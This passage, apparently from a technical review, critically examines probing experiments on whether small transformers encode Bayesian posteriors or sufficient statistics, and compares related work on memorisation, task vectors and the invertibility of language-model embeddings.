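For the rectangle data, the sufficient statistic is not an average. The basic grid has eight lines on each axis, numbered 0 to 7. There are 28 ways to choose two lines for a rectangle's left and right sides and 28 for its bottom and top, which gives $28\times 28=784$ rectangles. Zhang and colleagues drew one at random for each sequence and scattered either 20 or 50 points uniformly inside it. They trained the transformer on 20,000 sequences, fitted the probe on 19,000 and tested it on 1,000. The probe outputs 784 probabilities and has about 100,000 weights, far more than the probes for a single number.

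An ideal observer needs only the number of points and their bounding box (the lowest and highest coordinates on each axis). The bounding box determines which rectangles remain possible. Suppose two of these have areas 4 and 6. Each point is 1.5 times as likely under the smaller rectangle, so after 20 points the odds on the larger one are $(4/6)^{20}$, or about 0.0003 to 1. The posterior usually concentrates on the smallest grid rectangle that contains all the points.

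This also makes it possible to calculate how often an ideal observer would pick the true rectangle. The smallest rectangle around the points is the true one if at least one point falls in each of the true rectangle's outermost rows and columns. For a rectangle seven columns wide, the chance that 20 points all miss the leftmost column is $(6/7)^{20}$, or about 4.6%. The last column of the table averages such probabilities over all 784 rectangles. The other results are the preprint's averages over ten random seeds.

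| Grid | Points | Probe accuracy | Probe squared loss | Ideal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal widths | 20 | 87.3% | 0.173 | 97.9% |
| Equal widths | 50 | 99.5% | 0.008 | above 99.9% |
| Unequal widths | 20 | 66.0% | 0.290 | 92–95% |
| Unequal widths | 50 | 88.5% | 0.159 | 99.7–99.9% |

In the unequal grid, the strips between the lines are alternately 0.4 and 0.16 wide. The ideal accuracy is given as a range because it depends on whether the grid begins with a wide or a narrow strip. The squared loss must be a sum over the 784 probabilities, because an average could not be this large. If the posterior is concentrated on one rectangle, a probe that gave all 784 rectangles the same probability would have a loss of almost 1.

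With 50 points and equal widths, the probe's accuracy is close to the ideal. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower scores in the other settings to the difficulty of the task, but the uncertainty in the data explains only a small part of the drop. Moving from equal to unequal widths with 20 points lowers the ideal accuracy by 3 to 6 percentage points and the probe's accuracy by 21, so most of the loss must arise in the network or the probe. One likely reason is that the embedding doesn't locate the edges of the bounding box precisely enough. An error of 0.1 seldom matters when the grid lines are 1 apart, but it often does when they are 0.16 apart.

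The high accuracy with equal widths does not mean that the embedding contains a list of 784 probabilities. A linear layer with a softmax could find the right rectangle from the four coordinates of the bounding box. Let $m$ be the smallest horizontal coordinate among the points, and give the option "the left side is at grid line $i$" the score

$$c\Big(i\,m-\frac{i(i+1)}2\Big)$$

for some large constant $c$. Line $i+1$ beats line $i$ exactly when $m$ is greater than $i+1$, so the highest score always goes to the nearest grid line to the left of all the points. Similar scores for the other three sides complete the rectangle, and their sum is linear in the four coordinates. An embedding that stored only the bounding box could therefore do well on this test, even though the target was the full posterior.

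The preprint's plots of the embeddings fit this simpler format. Zhang and colleagues reduced each embedding from 128 numbers to two with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the embeddings vary most. In the resulting plot, sequences with similarly placed rectangles have nearby embeddings, and position also reflects the rectangle's height. A few stored coordinates would be enough to produce both patterns.

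However, the embedding must contain more than the mean and variance of the coordinates. With 50 points and equal widths, a rough normal approximation gives an accuracy a little above 90% for an observer who knows only those statistics, compared with the probe's 99.5%. The network must retain something closer to the extreme values, or perhaps the number of points in different parts of the grid.

If the rectangle network was also trained on squared error, the result is more surprising, because the best forecast of the next point is then the expected centre of the rectangle. Many rectangles share a centre, and an observer who knew only the centre would name the right rectangle at most 22% of the time. Tracking the edges would still help the network, because the midpoint between the lowest and highest coordinates estimates the centre much better than the average does. For 50 points in a rectangle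 7 units wide, the typical error is 0.10 for the midpoint and 0.29 for the average. A network that locates the centre from the extremes also has the information it needs about the rectangle's size.

### A hidden state that changes

In a hidden Markov model, the hidden quantity changes along the sequence. At each step the process is in one of several states, and that state determines the probabilities for both the word it emits and the state it moves to next.

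In a simple example, a process has two states, A and B, and stays in its current state with probability 0.9 at each step. State A emits the word "a" 80% of the time, and state B emits it 20% of the time; otherwise they emit "b". If both states are equally likely at first and the first word is "a", Bayes' rule raises the probability that the process was in A when it emitted that word to 0.80. The process may then switch states, so the probability that it will be in A for the second word is $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.1=0.74$. After "a, b", the probability that it will be in A for the third word is 0.43, and after "b, a" it is 0.57. The two histories contain the same words, but the more recent word counts for more, so a plain average over the past is a poor basis for prediction.

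Zhang and colleagues used four states and 64 words. With $z_{n+1}$ as the state that emits word $n+1$, they looked for the probabilities $p(z_{n+1}\mid x_{1:n})$, which correspond to the 0.74 in the example and which an ideal predictor needs for its next forecast. They compared this target with two others. One was $p(z_{n+1}\mid x_{1:n+1})$, the probabilities after word $n+1$ has arrived, which correspond to the 0.80. The other came from the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the single most likely path of states for a whole observed sequence. They tried to decode each target both from the embedding at word $n$ and from the one at word $n+1$. The preprint gives these accuracies, averaged over ten random seeds:

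| Target | Embedding at word $n$ | Embedding at word $n+1$ |
|---|---|---|
| State probabilities before word $n+1$ | 90.8% | 66.6% |
| State probabilities after word $n+1$ | 53.2% | 86.5% |
| Viterbi state for word $n+1$ | 59.8% | 80.8% |

The pattern was the same in a second version, where the states were harder to tell apart because their word distributions were more even. From the embedding at word $n$, the probe recovered the probabilities before word $n+1$ with 90.4% accuracy and the Viterbi state with 61.4% accuracy.

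Much of the gap between 90.8% and 59.8% arises because the Viterbi state for word $n+1$ depends on word $n+1$ itself, which the network has not received when it computes the embedding at word $n$. No probe could recover all of a target that depends on a later word. The same is true of the 53.2% in the row above. The gap is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that the embedding contains what prediction requires and little else. In the abstract of the 2025 article, Zhang and colleagues emphasise a similar contrast, that the information their theory identifies is easier to recover than related measures.

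A fairer comparison uses the embedding at word $n+1$, where the probe recovers the updated probabilities with 86.5% accuracy and the Viterbi state with 80.8%. This difference is much smaller, and some of it may reflect later words if the Viterbi algorithm ran over the full sequence. The 66.6% accuracy for the earlier state probabilities is more informative. By word $n+1$, the network has received everything needed to compute them, yet a linear probe recovers them much less well from this embedding than from the previous one. The standard deviation across seeds is large, at 20.9 percentage points, but the average is consistent with the network revising its estimate without keeping the old one in an easily readable form.

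The 86.5% also follows from how the network makes its next forecast. Predicting word $n+2$ depends on the state probabilities for that word, which are a linear function of the updated probabilities for word $n+1$. In the two-state example, subtracting 0.1 from 0.74 and dividing by 0.8 recovers the 0.80. This recovery is impossible when the current state has no influence on the next one. If each state persisted with probability 0.5, the prediction would be 0.5 whatever the updated probability. Zhang and colleagues report that the transition probabilities affect the results more when the target and the embedding do not match in time, and they offer this as the explanation for the large variation between seeds.

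In this experiment, unlike in the three-letter example that disproves the general proposition, next-word prediction forces the embedding to contain the state probabilities. The forecast is a mixture of four word distributions, weighted by the state probabilities. Only one set of weights produces a given forecast unless one of the four distributions is a combination of the others, which is very unlikely with 64 words and randomly drawn distributions. A network that predicts perfectly must therefore have embeddings that determine the state probabilities. The 90.8% is good evidence that the network has learned to track the state, but it does not show that the embedding contains more than the forecast. An untrained baseline would be useful here too, because a random network's embedding largely preserves the latest word, which is itself a clue to the state.

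Adam Shai and colleagues tested a more demanding prediction in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They studied a process with three hidden states, so an ideal observer's probabilities for those states can be plotted as a point in a triangle. Each new word moves the observer to another point, and the points the observer can reach form a fractal. They predicted that the same fractal would appear in the vectors passed between the transformer's layers, and they recovered it with linear regression. For some processes, several points give the same forecast for the next word and differ only in what they imply about later words. A network can drop this distinction in its last layer, where only the next forecast matters, and a probe of that layer alone would then miss information that earlier layers contain.

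## Tests on inputs from outside the training distribution

A network can do well on familiar data without computing a posterior that is accurate on other data. Researchers check for this by testing it on sequences that are unlikely or impossible under the training distribution. Bayes' rule applies to any data that the prior allows, so an exact Bayesian who expects a coin's bias to be near 0.2 will still come to estimate it near 0.8 if about 80% of a large number of flips are heads. A network that only looked up familiar cases would fail on such a coin.

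### Three changes of prior

Zhang and colleagues trained each network on sequences from one prior and then probed it on sequences from the same family with different settings. They did this for the three conjugate models but not for the rectangles or the hidden Markov model.

| Data | Training prior | Shifted prior | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | Beta(2, 8) | Beta(8, 2) | Average bias rises from 0.2 to 0.8 |
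| Waiting times | Gamma(2, 4) | Gamma(2, 1) | Average rate rises from 0.5 to 2 |
| Normal data | $\alpha_0=5,\ \beta_0=1,\ \mu_0=1,\ \lambda_0=1$ | $\alpha_0=2,\ \beta_0=1,\ \mu_0=5,\ \lambda_0=1$ | Average mean rises from 1 to 5, average variance from 0.25 to 1 |

The training data contain few if any sequences like the shifted coins and normal data. Under Beta(2, 8), only about 2 biases in 100,000 exceed 0.8, so the 10,000 training sequences probably include none. Among the shifted coins, 56% exceed that value. For the normal data, about 98% of the shifted sequences have a true mean above 3, compared with 6 in 10,000 training sequences. The change in waiting times is milder. The shifted waits are mostly short, and the network often received short waits in training because slow processes also produce many of them.

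Zhang and colleagues conclude in the preprint's abstract that transformers perform well in out-of-distribution cases. Their evidence is a second row of plots comparing decoded with true values for the shifted sequences. They give no error value or $R^2$ for either these sequences or the ordinary data, so it is hard to tell how much the shift reduced accuracy.

### Which probe, and which target?

Zhang and colleagues don't state whether they fitted a new probe to the shifted sequences or reused the one from the ordinary data. They come closest in their appendix, where they say they split each dataset into three sets, one to train the transformer, one to fit the probe and one to test it. That doesn't settle the question, because if they had done exactly this with the shifted data, they would have trained a new transformer on it, and the test would no longer be out of distribution.

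Reusing the original probe would be a stronger test than training a new one, because the original probe can succeed only if the network encodes unfamiliar values the same way as familiar ones. Success with a new probe would show only that some linear map can recover the target from the shifted embeddings.

They also leave open which prior defined the target posterior. They describe a Bayesian predictor as robust because it would simply update on data far from its prior, which suggests that the target kept the training prior. But they define the optimal Bayesian agent as one whose prior matches the process that generated the data, which would suggest the shifted prior. (The question does not arise for the probes of sample means and precisions, because these statistics involve no prior.)

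For the coins, the choice makes almost no visible difference. After 400 heads in 500 tosses, the training prior gives a posterior mean of 402/510, or 0.788, while the shifted prior and the plain fraction of heads both give 0.800. At a fixed length, a new linear probe could output any of the three equally well, so the test cannot distinguish a network that applies its training prior from one that only averages its inputs.

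Short sequences are much better for this purpose, because the prior has the weight of ten tosses:

| Heads in 10 tosses | Beta(2, 8) prior | Plain fraction | Beta(8, 2) prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

The network's own forecast can show whether it uses the training prior, without a probe. After eight heads in ten tosses, a forecast of 0.50 would mean that it does, and 0.80 would mean that it does not. Zhang and colleagues probed the embedding at the tenth item of normal sequences, including shifted ones, but their targets were the mean and standard deviation of the ten items, which do not depend on any prior.

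The precision of the normal data is more sensitive to the prior, even at full length. Suppose 500 items have a mean of 5 and a variance of 0.5. The posterior mean of the precision is 2.00 under the shifted prior and 1.90 under the training prior. They differ because the training prior ties the spread of the means to the spread of the data, so a mean four units from the expected value is evidence that the data are noisy. The gap is wider at higher precisions. Comparing results numerically with both targets might therefore show which prior the embedding reflects.

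The same data could also test whether the decodable variance is a by-product of units that measure each item's distance from 1. When the data are centred on 5, nearly every item is above 1, and the average distance is just the mean minus 1, so a reused probe that relied on those units would fail to recover the precision. A new probe could switch to units with thresholds near 5, if the network has any. Success with a reused probe would therefore be good evidence against the by-product explanation, but the preprint doesn't say whether the probe was reused or newly trained.

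### Data that the training mixture rules out

The Beta(2, 8) prior has positive density at every bias between 0 and 1, so a perfect Bayesian would reach the right answer after enough tosses. A prior can also exclude the true distribution. In *A Research Question*, an online note, the machine-learning researcher Ferenc Huszár imagines a model trained on sequences of two symbols, one of which has a probability of either 1/3 or 2/3, and asks what the model will predict when the true probability is 1/2.

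If the two candidate coins land heads with probability 1/3 and 2/3, each head doubles the odds on the 2/3 coin and each tail halves them, so after $h$ heads and $t$ tails the odds are $2^{h-t}$ to 1. When the coin is actually fair, $h-t$ is typically about 10 away from zero after 100 tosses, and a lead of 10 heads gives odds of 1,024 to 1. An exact Bayesian would therefore be nearly certain of a wrong answer most of the time, and would sometimes switch from one wrong answer to the other. Forecasting 1/3 or 2/3 gives an expected loss per toss about 0.06 higher than always forecasting 1/2. Huszár points out that a suitable mixture of the components could predict such data well, but Bayes' rule does not keep the posterior at that mixture.

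Good prediction on the training data doesn't determine whether a trained network would make the same mistake. Under the training mixture, the probability of exactly 250 heads in 500 tosses is about 6 in $10^{15}$, so such sequences have practically no effect on the training loss. Late in a long sequence, one network might apply Bayes' rule to the two coins whatever the observed fraction of heads. Another might do so when the fraction is near 1/3 or 2/3, but use the observed fraction as its prediction when it is near 1/2. Their training losses would be indistinguishable. Huszár calls such behaviour non-identifiable, meaning that the training distribution doesn't determine it. The network's behaviour on these sequences must then depend on its architecture and on how training happened to proceed.

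The shifted coins in the preprint are a milder case of the same problem. The prior allows biases above 0.8, but a finite training set contains almost no examples of them.

*Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (2024) is more optimistic. It presents simple tasks on which networks unexpectedly generalise beyond their training data, and argues that this should be expected if training makes the network approximate a posterior. It also distinguishes the limits of the posterior from the limits of the network's approximation to it. This distinction matters for scoring a test. In Huszár's fair-coin example, a network that forecast 2/3 might be following Bayes' rule exactly despite being wrong about the coin, while one that forecast the correct 1/2 would have departed from the rule.

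### Known chains and new chains

Experiments have produced networks of both kinds, and the number of different distributions in the training data strongly affects which kind emerges. The result goes back to 2023, when Allan Raventós and colleagues found that transformers trained on enough different linear regression tasks could solve new ones. Those trained on fewer tasks behaved like a Bayesian whose prior contained only the training tasks.

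Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, examined how this happens inside a two-layer transformer. They generated data from ten-state Markov chains, each with a table of probabilities for moving from the current state to the next. They drew $K$ tables at random from a broad distribution, fixed them, and generated every training sequence from one of the $K$ chains. To test generalisation, they drew new tables from the same distribution. The sequences are not exchangeable, but as in the coin game, a single hidden draw sets the probabilities for the whole sequence, with counts of transitions taking the place of counts of heads.

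They compared the networks with four ideal predictors:

| | Uses how often each state occurred | Uses which state followed which |
|---|---|---|
| Generalising | Forecasts each state from its frequency so far | Forecasts from what followed earlier occurrences of the current state |
| Memorising | Infers the known chain from the frequencies, then uses its table | Infers the known chain from the transitions, then uses its table |

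All four are Bayesian in form. A generalising predictor has the broad distribution as its prior, and a memorising predictor has a prior that gives each of the $K$ known chains equal probability. Suppose the current state $\mu$ has already been followed by some other state $n_\mu$ times, and by state $\tau$ on $m$ of those occasions. The two predictors that use transitions then give $\tau$ the probabilities

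$$\frac{m+1}{n_\mu+10}\quad\text{(generalising)},\qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K}p(k\mid x_{1:n})\,T^{(k)}_{\tau\mu}\quad\text{(memorising)},$$

where $T^{(k)}_{\tau\mu}$ is the probability that chain $k$ moves from $\mu$ to $\tau$. On a known chain, the memorising predictor needs less data to forecast well. On a new chain it is in the same position as the Bayesian with two wrong coins. So failure on unfamiliar data does not show that a network has no posterior. It may have one over the wrong set of possibilities.

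Early in training, nearly all the networks forecast from the frequencies of the states. What they learned next depended on $K$, the number of chains. With fewer than about 94, they memorised the chains, using the frequencies at first and gradually the transitions. With more than 94, they abruptly learned the generalising forecast based on transitions. If $K$ was below roughly 7,000, however, these networks began to memorise after enough further training. Gibson and colleagues expect networks to go on generalising indefinitely when $K$ is above that number.

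They explain the lower threshold as a race between generalisation and memorisation. The generalising mechanism takes about the same time to form whatever the number of chains $K$, but memorisation takes longer as $K$ grows. Whichever mechanism predicts well first reduces the training pressure for the other to develop. At $K=94$, networks that differed only in their random starting weights split into two groups, one that generalised early and one that never did. Slowing the learning of a key part of the generalising mechanism roughly doubled the threshold, and speeding up memorisation by giving the network the identity of the chain raised it about tenfold.

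The upper threshold is less certain, because a network that is still generalising might yet memorise if training continued. The figure of 7,000 comes from a curve fitted to how long networks generalised before their training loss fell below that of the ideal generalising predictor. This time grew rapidly with $K$, and the curve goes to infinity near 7,000. A separate extrapolation, from the share of chains that networks memorised, gives about 5,000. Gibson and colleagues attribute this threshold to limited capacity, mainly in the part of the network that turns its internal summary into transition probabilities.

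A network trained on 1,000 chains could therefore pass an out-of-distribution test at one point in training and do worse later, even as its training loss improved.

### What the memorising network stores

In the memorising networks that use transitions, the first layer converts each pair of neighbouring states into a vector. The second attention layer averages these vectors over the sequence, and the final feedforward network combines the average with the current state to make the forecast. Gibson and colleagues call this average a task vector. When they replaced a sequence's task vector with one from a different chain's sequence, the network's forecasts followed the other chain's table.

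An average over pairs could hold either the transition counts or the posterior over the $K$ chains. To find out which, the researchers trained one linear decoder to identify the chain and another to recover the transition statistics. Because each quantity carries information about the other, good performance by either decoder would be only weak evidence of which one the average holds. They therefore also trained two sets of comparison vectors, one optimised for identifying the chain and one for recovering the statistics. They rescaled each decoder's loss so that 0 was the loss with vectors optimised for that decoder's target and 1 was the loss with vectors optimised for the other target.

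The network's task vectors scored worse than 1 on the transition statistics at every $K$ and every network width tested. They scored better than 1 on the identity of the chain when $K$ was small enough for the width. The task vector therefore represented a posterior over known chains, not the statistics of the sequence. When there were too many chains for the width, neither score was better than 1, so this finding applies only to networks wide enough to distinguish their chains.

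On chains seen in training, a probe for transition probabilities could succeed even if the network had only memorised those chains, because identifying a chain is enough to determine its transition probabilities. Success on these chains therefore doesn't show that the network estimates the probabilities from the sequence. Testing on new chains distinguishes estimation from memorisation.

A network that averages over its context can still generalise rather than memorise. Gibson and colleagues built a simplified model with only the pair vectors, their average and the final decoder. The model generalised about as well as the ideal predictor when the average had at least about 100 numbers, enough for a full ten-by-ten table, and the training data contained enough chains. With few chains, it memorised even when the average was large enough for the whole table.

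### Task vectors for loaded dice

*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (Yan, Yang and Zhong, 2026) includes a task with exchangeable data. Each sequence consists of rolls of one loaded die, whose six probabilities are drawn from a uniform prior. It also includes linear regression and Markov chain tasks.

Yan and colleagues began with networks trained on just three dice. They defined the task vector of a die as the network's average internal vector on long sequences from that die, minus the average over all three dice. The three task vectors form a triangle. In the middle layers, a network's vector at each position was close to a point in this triangle plus a component for the latest roll. With little data the point was near the centre, and as evidence accumulated it moved towards the corner for the correct die. Expressed as weights on the three corners,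 the point closely tracked the exact posterior. When they moved it to a random place in the triangle, the network's forecasts shifted towards the forecast of the corresponding mixture of dice, with the divergence falling from 0.11 to 0.03.

A triangle has two dimensions, while the probabilities of a six-sided die can vary in five. If a network forecasts well for any die, its vectors must therefore be able to leave the triangle's plane. To see when this happens, Yan and colleagues trained networks on three common dice, which supplied 90% of the sequences, and one or more rare dice, which supplied the rest. As the number of rare dice grew, the networks' forecasts moved from those of a Bayesian who considers only the training dice to those of a Bayesian who estimates the probabilities from the rolls. Over the same range, the vectors for new dice moved out of the plane of the common dice until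 they were nearly perpendicular to it.

Near-perpendicularity alone is weak evidence, because in a space of 128 dimensions a random direction has on average less than 2% of its squared length in any given plane. Yan and colleagues acknowledge this and provide two better pieces of evidence. The vectors for new dice began training inside the plane, so the separation developed during learning. And suppressing different parts of the internal vectors had different effects. The table gives the resulting increase in loss for the dice task, as a percentage of the reduction that the context normally provides:

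| Part suppressed | Common dice | New dice |
|---|---|---|
| Plane of the common dice | 211% | 12% |
| Perpendicular directions chosen for their effect on rare dice | 4% | 96% |

Suppressing the same number of random perpendicular directions raised the loss by only 3%. So the network has one set of directions for recognising the common dice and another for estimating new ones, and a linear map can recover statistics of the rolls from the second set. The separation disappears in the last layers, where the signal for the next prediction dominates, so a last-layer probe could miss it.

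Yan and colleagues partly disagree with Gibson and colleagues about the role of capacity. When they kept the amount of data per rare task constant, the change from recognition to estimation disappeared over the range they could test. Widening the network from 32 to 512 dimensions only delayed the change. They conclude that networks estimate because they get too little data on each rare task to memorise it. In the experiments with Markov chains, a larger $K$ also meant fewer sequences per chain for the same amount of training, so varying the number of chains alone does not show whether the change is due to limited capacity or to limited data per chain.

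Yan and colleagues found a similar geometry in pretrained language models on word tasks such as English-to-French translation. The internal vectors approached the relevant task vector as examples accumulated in ordinary prompts, but stayed nearly perpendicular to the plane of the known tasks when the prompts contained an unnatural change to the words or answers. This part of the work is observational, since they did not alter the vectors in the pretrained models.

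### New parameters, new families and longer sequences

The shifts in the preprint change only the parameters within a known family, but success there rules out one kind of memorisation. Among 10,000 biases drawn from Beta(2, 8), the largest is typically around 0.75. A network with a posterior over only those biases would forecast about 0.75 for any coin above that value, which includes 70% of the shifted coins. If its embedding also did not distinguish these coins, the decoded means would level off near 0.75, and even a new probe could not tell the coins apart. Good recovery across the shifted range therefore suggests that the embedding reflects the observed fraction and not just a match to a training coin, but it does not show that the network combines this fraction with a prior.

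Zhang and colleagues did not test new families of distributions. One such test would give the network trained on normal data items drawn uniformly from an interval. An exact Bayesian model that still assumed normal data would compute the same sums as before, so its posterior would be well defined, although its forecast would have the wrong shape. That posterior is the fair comparison for the network. The test could also show how a probe measures spread. The average distance from the centre is 0.80 standard deviations for normal data and 0.87 for uniform data, so a probe that relied on average distance and was calibrated on normal data would overestimate the standard deviation of uniform data by about 8%. A probe that relied on the sum of squares would not have this error.

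The experiments also do not cover sequences longer than those in training. *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* links permutation invariance, meaning that reordering the past leaves the forecast unchanged, to robust performance on long sequences and under distribution shift. A standard transformer is not guaranteed to have this property because it receives information about positions, and positions past item 500 would be new to the networks in the preprint. Longer sequences would test whether attention still weights the items evenly at those positions. They would be a poor test of whether the embedding reflects the prior, because the prior's influence keeps shrinking as the sequence grows. A better test would apply a probe fitted at 500 tosses to embeddings taken after ten. If the embedding held only the fraction of heads, the probe would return 0.79 after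 eight heads in ten tosses, whereas the posterior mean under the training prior is 0.50.

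## Tests for token memorisation

A linear probe can recover the mean of ten tokens from an embedding that only stores them, since the probe can do the averaging itself. Token memorisation here means storing the tokens of the current sequence, which is different from memorising distributions seen in training, as some of the Markov chain networks did.

The embeddings in the 2024 preprint have ample room for a copy of the tokens. At the usual 32 bits per number, an embedding of 128 numbers holds 4,096 bits, and ten real-valued tokens need 320. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) adjusted a single input vector until a language model generated a chosen text from it. Llama-3-8B could reproduce 1,568 tokens this way. Kuratov and colleagues estimate that a vector of 2,048 numbers at 16 bits each could encode about 1,930 tokens from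 a vocabulary of 128,000. But they optimised these vectors directly for storage, so their result doesn't show how much of this capacity a network uses while predicting.

### The tenth-token test

Zhang and colleagues tested for memorisation on the normal data. They fitted linear probes to the embedding at the tenth token to predict the mean and standard deviation of the first ten tokens, and also the value of each of those tokens. The probes recovered the mean and standard deviation well. They also recovered the tenth token perfectly, but their estimates of the other nine were noisy. Zhang and colleagues conclude that memorisation is generally absent, and the abstract of their 2025 article repeats this conclusion without restricting it to this dataset.

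The perfect recovery of the tenth token shows that the embedding is not a minimal summary, and it deserves more attention than the preprint gives it. In exchangeable data the latest token matters no more than any other, so a predictor that has the right totals does not need a separate record of it. The record is probably a by-product of the architecture, which lets much of the latest token's vector pass through to the last layer.

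The standard deviation is better evidence against copying than the noisy estimates are. Every sequence has an equally likely mirror image, with each value reflected about 1 and the same standard deviation. If the embedding held the ten values unaltered, any weighted sum that raised the prediction for one sequence would lower it equally for its mirror image, so no set of weights could do better than a constant guess. A linear probe that recovers the standard deviation must therefore be using values that the network has transformed. The network may still have transformed the tokens one at a time and stored the results separately.

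### What a summary alone would recover

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the decoded values of the nine earlier tokens correlate with the true ones. They expect some correlation, since even one token carries information about the distribution that generated the others. They don't calculate its expected size, although their settings determine it.

With $\alpha_0=5$ and $\beta_0=1$, the variance of the tokens around their sequence's true mean is on average $\beta_0/(\alpha_0-1)=0.25$. Because $\lambda_0=1$, the true means also vary across sequences with a variance of 0.25, so a token's total variance is 0.5.

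Now imagine an observer who knows only the mean $m$ of the ten tokens and the value of the tenth. The average of the other nine must be $(10m-x_{10})/9$. As every ordering of those nine is equally likely, this average is the best estimate of each one. The expected squared error is the variance of a token around the average of its group of nine, which is $\tfrac89\times0.25$, or about 0.22. The observer's score is then

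$$R^2=1-\frac{\tfrac89\times 0.25}{0.5}=\frac59\approx 0.56.$$

This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.75 between estimated and true values. The typical error would be 0.47, compared with a standard deviation of 0.71 for the tokens. For comparison, an observer who knew only the tenth token would reach an $R^2$ of 0.25.

So for a pure summary, a plot of decoded against true values would show a clear upward trend with a lot of scatter. The preprint describes plots like this, but an embedding with partial copies of the tokens could also produce them. An $R^2$ of 0.75 would mean that the embedding contained a lot of information about individual tokens, yet the typical error would still be 0.35. The preprint reports no $R^2$ for any of the nine tokens, so its conclusion about memorisation rests on the noise visible in the plots. An $R^2$ well below 0.56 would suggest a badly fitted probe,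 because the mean and the tenth token are both linearly readable and together are enough to reach that benchmark.

An observer who knew all nine values but not their order would still have to guess the average for each position, and would again score 0.56. An embedding could therefore contain the complete list of values without their order and still pass the tenth-token test. This kind of copy is more plausible for exchangeable data, because the order is useless and attention that averages over positions tends to lose it. One could test for it by training a linear probe to predict a target such as the average cubed deviation from the mean, which measures how lopsided the ten values are. A linear probe with access only to the mean, the standard deviation and the tenth token could not predict this quantity at all, so any success would come from additional information about the values.

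Coin tosses would make a more sensitive test than normal data, but the preprint reports the test only for the normal data. Under the Beta(2, 8) prior, a toss has a variance of 0.16, of which differences between coins account for only 0.015. The same calculation gives a benchmark of 0.19, so the gap between a summary and a copy would be much wider.

### Different prompts, different embeddings

A recent theorem seems to contradict the claim that embeddings don't memorise tokens. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that a decoder-only (autoregressive) transformer almost surely maps different prompts to different vectors at the last token. This mapping is therefore injective, and one can in principle recover the prompt from the vector.

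The proof treats the squared distance between the final vectors of two different prompts as a function of the network's weights. If every component of the network is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, this distance is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. Finding one network that separates the prompts rules out the first case. For instance, if the prompts first differ at an early position, an attention head that attends almost entirely to that position can carry the difference to the final vector. Randomly initialised weights therefore have probability zero of making the two vectors coincide.

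Nikolaou and colleagues show that training does not push the weights into the exceptional set, because a step of gradient descent can stretch or bend a region of weight space but almost never flattens it to zero volume. The argument covers any finite number of steps with step sizes between 0 and 1, and it also covers training on small batches.

The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length and smooth activation functions such as GELU or tanh. Prompts can still collide if two tokens have the same input vector, or because of rounding or non-smooth activations. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions when they compared the final vectors of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, in each of several pretrained models. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.62 apart, compared with a collision threshold of one millionth.

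They also built an algorithm, SIPIT, that reconstructs the prompt. The vector at the first position depends only on the first token, so the algorithm runs candidate tokens through the network until one reproduces the observed vector. It then fixes that token and repeats the search at each later position in turn. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SIPIT recovered every token from the internal vectors of GPT-2 Small, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. An exhaustive search through the vocabulary at each position took over an hour.

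But SIPIT needs the vectors at all positions, and the tenth-token test concerns just one. A search from the last vector alone would have to try whole prompts. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ prompts of length 20. The theorem guarantees that only one of them matches but gives no practical way to find it.

The search is easy for short sequences of coin tosses. There are only 1,024 sequences of ten tosses, so one could run them all through the network, store each one's tenth embedding, and identify any later sequence by looking up its embedding. If no two embeddings coincide, this would recover all ten tosses perfectly, even from a network that had learned an excellent summary. The theorem may not cover the preprint's coin network exactly, because Zhang and colleagues trained with Adam, a variant of gradient descent, and don't specify the activation function. But neither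 fact gives much reason to expect any of these 1,024 embeddings to coincide.

The theorem doesn't cover the normally distributed data, because real-valued tokens don't form a finite vocabulary. Its conclusion is false for long sequences of these data. Any continuous function from 500 real numbers to 128 must give some different sequences the same embedding. This obstacle doesn't arise for sequences of ten numbers.

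Injectivity also implies the proposition's conclusion that embeddings are sufficient statistics. The three-letter example showed that a perfect predictor could give the histories a, a and b, c the same embedding. A transformer that satisfies the theorem's assumptions almost surely gives them different embeddings. Its embedding determines the whole sequence and is therefore sufficient. The same is true of an untrained network with random weights, so sufficiency alone is not evidence of learning. The interesting question is which facts about the sequence are easy to read from the embedding.

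### Present but hard to read

Nikolaou and colleagues argue that if a probe fails, the reason is not that the information is missing. Under their assumptions this is correct, but the information may be extremely faint. Suppose that two coordinates of an embedding are

$$u=\frac{x_1+x_2+\dots+x_{10}}{10},\qquad v=\frac{1.01\,x_1+x_2+\dots+x_{10}}{10}.$$

The coordinates $u$ and $v$ are both almost exactly the mean, but $x_1=1000\,(v-u)$, so even a linear probe could recover the first token in exact arithmetic. The probe would need weights of 1,000 and −1,000, and an error of 0.001 in one coordinate would shift its output by 1, which is more than the standard deviation of the tokens. It would therefore be strange to describe this embedding as a copy of the first token.

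The example also shows that a probe's accuracy can depend on how it is fitted. Zhang and colleagues fitted theirs in small steps, with learning rates between 0.001 and 0.01. This procedure finds patterns that vary strongly across embeddings long before it finds weights as extreme as these. Solving directly for the best linear probe might recover the nine tokens more accurately from the same embeddings. Noisy recovery is therefore evidence that the tokens are not prominent in the embedding, but the embedding may still encode them.

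### How much of a text a decoder can recover

Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, asks what one could recover from a language model's embeddings with a realistic effort, more than a linear probe but less than an unlimited search, and distinguishes several meanings of "invertible". Transformers are not invertible in the strict mathematical sense, which allows any vectors as inputs, but they almost always are on a finite collection of texts, since no two texts are likely to share an embedding. Badger's own test is whether one can in practice find an inverse within about 96 hours of computation on a V100 graphics processor.

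For each model, Badger froze the weights and trained a second network, a decoder, to regenerate the entire input from the last layer's vector at the last token. The decoder was usually as large as the model under study, which made it far more powerful than a linear probe. On web texts of 512 tokens, it recovered 5.0% of the tokens from the embeddings of a small transformer trained on next-token prediction and 4.7% from those of an untrained transformer.

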